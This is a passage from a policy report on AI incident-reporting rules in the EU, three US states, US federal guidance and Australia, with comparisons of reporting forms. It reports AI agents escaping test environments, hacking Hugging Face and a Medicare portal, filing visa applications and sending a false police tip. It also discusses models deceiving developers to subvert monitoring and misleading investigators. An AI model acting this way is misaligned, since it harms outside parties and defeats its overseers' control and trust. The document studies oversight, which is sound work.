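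The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the deadlines. Providers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Like Article 73, it gives providers 2 days to report infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm. It adds a limit of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and which an attacker would need to copy it.

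Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events, and any patterns found by monitoring the model after release. Signatories must also tell users and the companies building on their models how to report incidents to them. They must keep their records for at least five years.

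These provisions make the rules for AI models more useful for learning from incidents than requiring a single report would. A first report filed within two days will often be wrong about the cause, and later reports let the developer correct it, although the developer is still investigating its own incident.

The Commission published a separate form for these reports on 4 November 2025. The form's fields follow the Code's reporting commitment, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Developers who have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have the same legal duty. The Commission expects them to report how they intend to comply with the Act, and accepts incident reports through the same channel.

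### The AI Office's powers and the maximum fines

During the first year that Article 55 applied, the AI Office could receive reports but could not punish a developer for failing to send one. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and request that the provider restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine for a model provider is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

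The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over those in very large online platforms and search engines. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain its system or keep its data. These companies can be fined up to the same 3 per cent or €15 million for breaches, and up to 1 per cent or €7.5 million for giving the office misleading information.

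The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on such a company until it cooperates. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for a breach would be €600 million, and the daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million.

The AI Office can also gather information beyond what companies choose to report. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models and suspect the model's provider of breaking the rules. On 24 August 2026 it sent model providers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission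 had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Whether an attack without lasting damage counts

In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office, and commentators disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

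The case against a duty to report rests on the definition of a serious incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, reads some files and leaves. Nobody has died, the servers still work, and no property or ecosystem has suffered serious damage, so the intrusion would count only if it breached fundamental rights. If the files held personal data, it might have breached data protection law, which protects a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But if the Commission also applied the large-scale test in its draft guidance to models, a few files would probably not be enough.

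Supporters of a duty can reply that this definition was written for AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models. The Commission acknowledges the mismatch in its draft guidance and refers model developers to the Code and to its separate guidelines on how it applies the term "serious incident". The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would make little sense if such breaches counted only when they also caused one of the listed harms. The purpose of Article 55 also supports a broader reading of the term, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects on public security as well as actual ones. If a regulator had to wait for irreversible damage, it would often learn of a dangerous model too late.

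Neither the Code nor the guidelines can change the Act, which weakens this reply. The Omnibus describes the Code as having "limited legal effect", and signing it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that its guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but also that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines therefore predict what the AI Office will do well, but what the court would decide much less reliably. Most signatories will probably report, because filing a report costs little, while a developer that relies on the narrow reading has to be willing to defend it in court with up to 3 per cent of its turnover at stake.

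The Act may be harder to apply to unreleased models, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer whose unreleased model attacked an outside company during a test could argue that it had no duty under Article 55, however much damage the model did.

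## United States: state reporting laws and federal guidance

Laws in three US states cover unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. They apply to a developer once it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it ever releases the model. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. No federal statute clearly requires such reports, and federal officials have relied on requests and voluntary guidance.

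### Who has to report, and to whom

The three laws share their main thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies may meet both thresholds today, but the number could rise quickly by 2030.

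SB 53 counts the computing power used for both initial training and later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the law's computing threshold by splitting the work into stages. Every frontier developer in California must report incidents, but the fine for failing to report applies only to large developers, a category based on revenue. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and had little revenue would therefore have to report incidents but wouldn't be fined for failing to do so.

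Many descriptions of the RAISE Act are out of date because they cover the stricter bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, which set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In New York, the legislature takes up such changes after the signing, as separate "chapter amendments". KPMG's comparison and the table both use the amended terms, although in August 2026 KPMG described the amendments as still going through the legislature.

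| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to police or a public safety agency | Same | Same |
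| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | KPMG lists no specific exemption | Exempt from the public records law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
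| Protection for staff who report risks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual public summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
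- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. KPMG finds the same definition in all three laws.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or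 user.

The amount of harm required therefore varies widely. One person's broken arm is enough if a loss of control caused it, but an incident that qualifies only as a catastrophic risk seems to require harm on the scale given in that term's definition. Deception of the developer requires no injury. California's interpretation of these requirements began to matter in practice after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

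The state definition is much narrower than the one in the EU's Code of Practice. For example, if someone steals a copy of a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed, a company that has signed the Code must report the theft within five days. The three state laws do not require a report until someone is injured or killed, which may be months after the theft.

### How the deadlines and penalties would work

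Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that criminals stole its model's weights and used them in an attack that injured several people. If each period runs from discovery, the developer must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday 4 March and to California by Tuesday 16 March. If the criminals could soon attack again and kill someone, the developer must also warn the police or a public safety agency by Tuesday 2 March.

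Each law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly within its state. A widely used model will probably fall under all three, so from 2027 its developer would in practice have to report within 72 hours. SB 53 lets a developer amend its first report.

California's SB 53 requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Unlike the EU's Code, it doesn't require a root cause analysis. An official could therefore learn from a Californian report that a model had deceived its developer, but not which training method or missing safeguard made that possible, though someone writing technical standards would find the cause more useful.

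Every three months, large developers must also send each state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials could learn from these summaries about risks from an unreleased model before an incident occurs. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the rules on their published safety frameworks. An auditor who reads internal records might also find an incident that the company never reported.

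California and Illinois exempt the reports from their public records laws, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them by request. If New York has no specific exemption, its general records law will apply, including that law's exception for trade secrets. A court can still order a company to hand over its internal files in a lawsuit. In Illinois, the Attorney General both receives the reports and can sue developers for violating the Act. This dual role may help with accountability, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep each report short.

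The public will see only annual summaries with the names removed. Officials may also have to remove most of the detail, because there are so few developers that a description of an unusual failure could identify the company.

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.005 per cent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3 per cent. A large developer has more to fear from a public lawsuit by the state, or from an employee revealing that it hid an incident. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks and report concerns to the authorities. KPMG finds no such protection in the RAISE Act.

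### Federal requests without a federal duty

Under the three state laws, a developer can follow federal reporting rules or guidance instead of the state's if the federal ones are meant to address catastrophic risk and are at least as strict. No federal rule clearly meets both conditions yet. CIRCIA, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, still has no final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the rule was awaiting White House review.

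The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI without offering a mandatory replacement. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on them in 2025 but dropped it. In August 2026, KPMG said it was unclear whether the administration would challenge any of the three frontier laws.

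In September 2026 the White House reached an accord with AI developers that asks them to disclose incidents. In early October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI. After Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed real visa applications, the task force told developers they must report such incidents immediately and repair any damage promptly. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, as Hoefer recounts.

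In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building this system, and the White House does not appear to have published a finished process since. Developers know that the government wants to hear about incidents, but they have no public rule on which ones to report, how soon, or what officials may do with the information.

The task force said "must", but no statute clearly lets it punish a developer that doesn't report. The government can apply pressure in other ways. In June 2026 it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. A company whose sales depend on such decisions has good reason to cooperate, perhaps more than if it faced a $1 million fine. But informal pressure can change with the administration, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

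Congress has not created a reporting duty either. In an October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). The news site CyberScoop has also covered a bill to create a federal body that would investigate hacks carried out by AI. Such a body could find causes that a company's own report leaves out, but someone would still need to inform it of the hacks. CSIS expects the state laws to influence any federal bill on frontier AI.

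### What the October 2026 guidance means by a control incident

The most detailed federal guidance on the subject is voluntary. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at frontier companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

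In mid-October, NIST, the NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST is the federal standards agency and houses the American AI safety institute. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

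The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator, the organisation running them. The limits may be policies, controls or security measures, and they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. They can be implicit. For example, if the task was plainly to fill in a practice form, the operator need not have explicitly told the agent to stay off a live government website. The incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

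"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent reads and obeys it (an attack called prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so they do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a model in which someone has deliberately planted a hidden flaw the same way.

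They also separate control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. If an agent breaks into another company's servers without instructions, the agent's operator has had a control incident and the other company has had a cybersecurity incident.

The victim of a break-in by an AI agent can close the hole and change the passwords, but this does nothing about the agent's tendency to break in. The operator has to find out why the agent acted as it did, using records that the victim doesn't have. A reporting system designed only for hacking victims would also miss control incidents that involve no hacking, such as an agent moving machinery or making a payment without authority.

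The table applies the state and federal definitions to four invented events.

| Event | Critical safety incident under state law | SI control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, with no injuries | No | No, since no agent acted | Yes |
| An agent obeys a command hidden in a web page and deletes a customer's files | No | No, since an attacker gave the command | Yes |
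| An office agent pays a large invoice without authority | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A frontier model secretly switches off its developer's monitoring during ordinary work | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably, as a breach of security policy |

The agent's behaviour alone may not show whether an event belongs in the second row or the third. An investigator who finds an unauthorised payment has to check everything the agent read beforehand for a hidden command. If the operator did not keep that material, nobody can classify the event with confidence.

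The guidance defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". A near miss in this sense comes close to a control failure, rather than to harm. The State Department processed none of the visa applications and said that its systems were never compromised, so the episode would count as a near miss under many safety systems. However, it fits the federal definition of a full control incident, because the model crossed the boundary of its task. A federal near miss would be closer to an agent finding an unguarded route out of its test environment just before an engineer closes it.

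The definition is open to interpretation, particularly the word "significant". Agents often take small steps that nobody asked for, such as installing a missing program, and a company that recorded all of them would make the serious cases hard to find. The agencies advise developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list common severity scores as future work. Until common scores exist, two companies could both follow the guidance and produce counts that aren't comparable.

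Even the agencies describe control incidents inconsistently. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Read strictly, this would exclude a case the guidance includes, in which an agent defeats its developer's monitoring but affects nothing else. Developers should follow the guidance because it contains the formal definition.

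### Evidence, affected parties, government and the public

Under the guidance, companies should collect and keep evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, and investigate the root cause. Their logs should be resistant to tampering. Ordinary security teams want this too, in case an intruder tries to hide evidence, but here the agent under investigation may have had access to the records. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. Investigators therefore can't simply trust the agent's account of what happened.

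Companies should also write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the agents. Senior executives should help decide whether to pause or resume a project. These steps come much closer to providing a useful account of a failure than the four items California requires, but they are voluntary.

The guidance has three separate practices for communicating outside the company: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The separation makes sense because each audience needs different information. If an agent has entered another company's servers, that company needs to know immediately which files it touched. Officials need enough detail to tell whether other developers face the same problem, and the guidance provides channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. A public account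 helps developers and researchers whom the agencies might not think to contact, although it may have to omit security holes that nobody has fixed yet.

The agencies also advise developers to create channels through which outsiders can report an agent's behaviour to them. Outsiders can use these channels only if they know an AI was involved, and sometimes they don't. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of about two months, as Hoefer describes. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew of the tip, and a reporting deadline that begins at discovery, as California's does, would not have shortened that part.

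Faster detection depends on monitoring. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The guidance recommends working with independent external auditors. According to Johnson, critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic already depend too heavily on a few small organisations, including METR, and question why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have more experience investigating break-ins, but it may not help them explain why a model carried one out.

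The guidance calls for candid after-action reports, but companies avoid writing such reports because they could be used against them in court. Voluntary guidance cannot protect a company from lawsuits. A safe harbour, meaning a rule that limits how others may use a report against the company that made it, would probably require legislation.

In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on SI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists areas for future work, including sharing incident information, clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for, and updating NIST's general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

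### Whether size thresholds miss the wrong systems

The guidance has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The state laws exclude most of those companies. J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, think this exclusion is a serious mistake.

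Matias and Zhang object that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to what an agent can do once someone gives it tools. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang propose criteria based on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it.

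The laws do not exempt open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that trained one with more than 10²⁶ operations would have the same duties as any other. But once people run the model on their own computers, its developer can no longer see what it does. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy a model. They also call for standards for reporting and analyzing incidents, cheaper ways to report, and stronger rules on conflicts of interest.

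The case for narrow thresholds is partly political. CSIS concludes that modest proposals passed while heavier ones failed. California's earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on computing providers as well as developers and required the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after strong industry opposition. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost mandatory outside evaluation before becoming law. Stricter requirements now seem more able to pass, since Illinois enacted compulsory audits in 2026.

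A threshold based on computing power also has practical advantages. Before releasing a model, a developer can calculate how much computing power it has used, whereas companies could dispute for years how autonomous an agent is. Large developers can afford staff to investigate incidents, and a state office that receives only a few reports can read them properly. If the aim is to prevent disasters that kill dozens of people, it is reasonable to start with the most capable models. But small models keep improving, so a fixed threshold covers less of the danger each year. Officials will review the definitions annually, and the states can revise them, but a lower threshold would still be only a rough measure of what a model can do.

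Lowering the revenue threshold would also do less to bring in reports about everyday agents than the dispute suggests. Meta's Muse agents had more than four million users by early October 2026, and Meta's revenue is far above the threshold. If the model behind the agents is large enough, Meta must already report critical safety incidents. But if a Muse agent emptied a customer's bank account, that would not normally count as a critical safety incident, because nobody would be injured, the agent would not have deceived Meta, and the damage would be far below $1 billion. The false police tip would not normally count either. To learn about failures like these, a state would have to change its definition of an incident as well as its definition of a developer.

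A broader mandatory system would bring in far more reports, many of them trivial, from businesses with nobody trained to investigate. A more modest approach would keep the mandatory duty for frontier developers and make voluntary reporting easy for everyone else. California and Illinois already provide for reports from the public, and SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. But both channels are for critical safety incidents, which would not include a shopkeeper's AI agent ordering 500 unwanted fridges.

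## Other national rules and the search for a common report

Legislators outside the EU and the United States also have to choose between a narrow reporting duty and a broad one. By November 2025, Wei and Heim had found mandates for general-purpose AI in two other countries, China and South Korea. In April 2026 Australia still intended to deal with AI risks mainly through existing laws (Australian Government, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, 2026). In September OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had got into an Australian Medicare portal, and by November the prime minister had promised a reporting duty.

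### Australia's proposed duty to report

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, known as PM&C, led a review of how the government had handled the breach. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* makes 18 recommendations, and the government has accepted them all. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released them on 10 November 2026, he also announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

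- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), although *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) describes the duties as if companies already had them. Companies would have a binding, AI-specific duty to report to "the government", but Albanese's announcement gave no deadline in hours or days.

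It is also unclear which incidents companies would have to report. So's list of duties mentions only cybersecurity incidents, while Xinhua's account mentions incidents in general. PM&C's own recommendation is broader than a cybersecurity rule, asking the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting on AI safety, including misaligned behaviour (an AI acting against its developer's or user's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents. A law limited to cybersecurity would probably exclude misbehaviour that involves no hacking.

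Which office receives the reports also matters. PM&C concluded that Australia's procedures work well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one. It also noted that developers know the most about how their own models behave, so the receiving office will need people who can question a developer's explanation.

### Protecting those who report

PM&C also recommended that the government explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses. One option is to protect those who disclose them, in a way "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", which restrict how Australian agencies can use what companies tell them about cyber incidents. PM&C separately recommended that officials consider new criminal penalties, which could include a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm, if the company "fails to take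 reasonable steps to prevent that harm."

Such an offence would avoid a difficulty in American law. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. If an agent broke in by itself, prosecutors might not find anyone who intended it. Under the Australian proposal, they would examine what the company had done beforehand to prevent the harm. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks fines can hardly be large enough to affect such wealthy firms.

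The two recommendations could work against each other. A company that promptly reports an agent's break-in might give prosecutors their first evidence of a crime. The government could bar prosecutors from using the report but let them gather other evidence. Companies would still have some reason to stay silent, because prosecutors wouldn't look for other evidence of an incident they didn't know about.

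In *AI near misses*, Tsipursky proposes treating companies according to how they respond to a failure. A company that finds a problem, contains it, reports it promptly and corrects it would get credit, while one that suppresses evidence or keeps using a system with a known fault would face stronger consequences. This would give companies a reason to report early, but it does not settle what should happen to one that reports promptly after taking few precautions.

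Tsipursky also proposes a public register of near misses, run by Australia's AI safety institute. The register would leave out minor errors and include events that reveal a recurring failure, threaten an important right or service, affect many people or expose a weakness that could later cause serious harm. Each entry would explain how someone detected the problem, what prevented greater harm, what the organisation changed and whether the failure recurred. Regulators could receive fuller reports in confidence. Publishing what prevented greater harm would help other organisations copy the safeguard, but a small council or business could struggle to judge whether an error threatened an "important" right.

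### What a common report would contain

If each country designs its own form, officials will have trouble combining the answers. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. The framework uses the OECD's existing definition of an incident and is meant as a benchmark across countries and industries. In the same year Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, proposed the components of a mandatory reporting regime. Sidhu and colleagues compared both with the European Commission's form.

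People who design incident report forms disagree about their purpose. A report can contain enough detail to explain a failure, or just enough to show officials that the failure needs investigating. It can also help officials spot patterns, such as repeated failures among models that lack a particular safeguard. A first report filed within days can seldom do all three.

Suppose a town council in Ireland uses an AI system to review housing payments. On 1 September the system reads the date 5/11/2026 as 11 May instead of 5 November and lists 40 families' entitlements as expired. A clerk approves the list without checking it, and separate payment software stops their payments. On 15 September a mother complains that she cannot pay her rent. The council corrects the error on 18 September and pays the families what it owes them on 2 October.

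The table shows how the council might fill in the main parts of the OECD form. The last column shows what Sidhu and colleagues list for the Commission's form. They appear to describe the form for high-risk systems, since they mention serial numbers and firmware versions.

| Part of the OECD form | What the council would enter | Closest part of the Commission's form |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Began on 1 September, found on 15 September | Start, detection and end dates |
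| Context and rights of use | Reviewing housing payments under the supplier's licence | Mainly details that identify the product |
| Autonomy | The system recommends and a clerk approves | None listed |
| Interacting systems | Payment software carried out the decision | None listed |
| Role in the harm | Contributing factor, along with the clerk's approval | An open question about the likely cause |
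| Type of cause | Overreliance on the AI | The same open question |
| Level of the failure | System: the software read dates in the wrong format | An open question about what went wrong |
| Harm | Lost income and missed rent | Type and severity of harm |
| People affected | 40 families, including children | Users affected |

The last row shows the most important gap. The council's clerks use the system, not the families, so if the council answered the Commission's question literally, it might report that the incident had affected one user, or none. The OECD form covers a wider range of people and organisations, including children, businesses and trade unions.

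The Commission's form also has no separate place for the clerk's overreliance on the system. A careful official would mention it in the written answers, but someone in a hurry might write only "date error". Anyone searching thousands of reports for cases of overreliance would then miss this one. Boxes to tick make such searches easier, but the council could blame the clerk by ticking "human error" and leave out that its managers had expected her to approve 300 cases a day.

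The Commission asks for only a likely cause in the first report and leaves the definite root causes for the final one, which is an advantage early in an investigation. On 15 September the council knows that a family has lost its money but not yet why. If it had to choose among detailed technical causes that day, it would be guessing, and the guess could end up in the statistics.

Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission does not define an incident's "end date". In the housing case, it could be 18 September, when the council corrected the error, or 2 October, when the families received their money. If councils were split evenly between these two approaches, comparing how long incidents last would mean little.

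### Two more detailed proposals

Dixon and Frase's plan for CSET would require more technical documentation than the other two. Reporters would supply system cards, model cards and datasheets, which describe an AI system, its model and its data. An Irish council probably has none of these and would have to ask its supplier. The plan also adds ways to describe harm, including how often it occurs and whether anyone can put it right. The council can replace the missing payments, but if a family had lost its home, later payment would not fully repair the damage.

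They would also require reports of near misses and of incidents of any severity. Supporters argue that some harms look minor in one place and serious only when officials add them up. Officials might take one late housing payment for a clerical mistake, for example, but would have reason to withdraw software that caused thousands of them. But as with any low threshold, officials may take longer to find the worst cases.

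Sidhu and colleagues drafted their own template, which would solve several of these problems. It defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning, so the council would enter 18 September. Reporters would mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and count affected users and non-users separately. An identification number would link the first report to later ones. The template also has a field for the model's name and version, which the Commission's high-risk form lacks.

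The template also has weaknesses. Reporters must give their names, so a clerk who fears losing her job could not use it anonymously. They must also say who was harmed and how, which doesn't suit near misses well. If the clerk had noticed the wrong dates and rejected the list, she would have no affected family to describe. Sidhu and colleagues present the template as a starting point, and a separate version for near misses is an obvious next step.

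However good the form is, a report can only include facts that someone recorded. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Some companies may do more than they publish. Keeping better records also creates a privacy risk, because housing claims contain sensitive details and attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymised data.

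### What shared reports would allow

If 25 councils used the same software and each stopped payments to 40 families, each council might think the error was local. With comparable reports, an official could connect the 25 cases by software version and type of failure, learn that 1,000 families had lost money, and warn other councils the same day. National totals would still not be comparable until officials in different countries agreed whether to count this as one incident or 25.

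A common form could also save companies from writing several accounts of one event. Suppose someone steals a frontier model's weights and uses them in an attack that injures people. From 2027, the developer could have to report to three US states and the EU's AI Office, with different deadlines. With a common form, it could record the facts once, mark what it did not yet know, and send each office the parts it was entitled to. It could send later findings to all of them under the same identification number.

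A common report would work only if each government accepted the shared form. A country that needed extra information could add a question without changing the rest. The form would save regulators less work if every country rewrote the common questions to match its own legal terms.

### Different laws and secret reports

The council could complete the OECD form without knowing whether it had to report the missed payments to anyone. The missed payments could count as an incident under the OECD's definition because they harmed people's property or rights. In the EU, they would probably be reportable only if they breached laws protecting fundamental rights, and 40 families might be too few to qualify under the Commission's draft guidance. California's law would not cover them. Australia's planned reporting duty would probably not apply either, because it is meant for frontier AI companies and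 the council's supplier is unlikely to be one.

It can also be unclear whether much larger incidents must be reported. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in the American state laws. In the EU, a better form would have made OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack easier to compare with others, but it would not have settled whether the company had to report the attack.

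Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between systems for classifying incidents and legal definitions of them. Several classification systems can coexist, because researchers may want to sort the same events by cause for one purpose and by harm for another. Conflicting legal definitions create more trouble, since they determine who must report. Governments could keep their own reporting thresholds and still agree on how to describe an event once a company reports it. This would be easier than agreeing on one threshold, and would make descriptions of reported incidents comparable across countries. The number of reports would still not be comparable, because a country with a broad reporting duty would collect more of them.

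Secrecy is the other obstacle. Banks and trading firms, for example, report many failures to regulators in confidence. Publishing the details could frighten investors, reveal trade secrets or help other traders profit from the failure. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok searched public AI incident databases in December 2024 for algorithmic trading incidents that had appeared in the news or on regulators' websites, and found that several were missing (*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, 2025).

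One proposal would create an international database in which only financial regulators could file reports. A regulator would include an incident if AI-driven trading moved a price by more than 5 per cent, or if trading volume differed by more than 20 per cent from its 30-day average. Each report would have 15 required fields, with percentages instead of exact sums. To make firms harder to identify, it would omit dates and times.

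Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on 2,999 synthetic incidents modelled on published ones. They were able to group the incidents by pattern, including possible market manipulation. This shows that it is possible to analyse such a database, but the patterns may reflect how the researchers made the data, so they are little evidence of how AI fails in real markets.

Leaving out the dates also makes the database less useful for its main purpose. Gupta and colleagues want it to reveal systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some firms will spread through the whole market. To detect that risk, a regulator needs to know whether trading systems in Tokyo, London and New York failed on the same day or in three different years. Without dates, a single crash reported by three regulators could also look like three crashes. Regulators could share exact times with one another confidentially and publish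 only the year. This would protect firms almost as well as leaving out the dates, and regulators would still have the evidence they need most.

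## How the rules performed in the agent incidents of 2026

As GovAI notes, people learned of the agent incidents of 2026 from outside researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into and the developers' own announcements. No reporting law brought the incidents to public attention, but such a law can still work if it only produces confidential reports to officials. A fairer test is whether the authorities heard of each incident, how soon, and whether the rules played any part in that.

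### What happened, and who noticed

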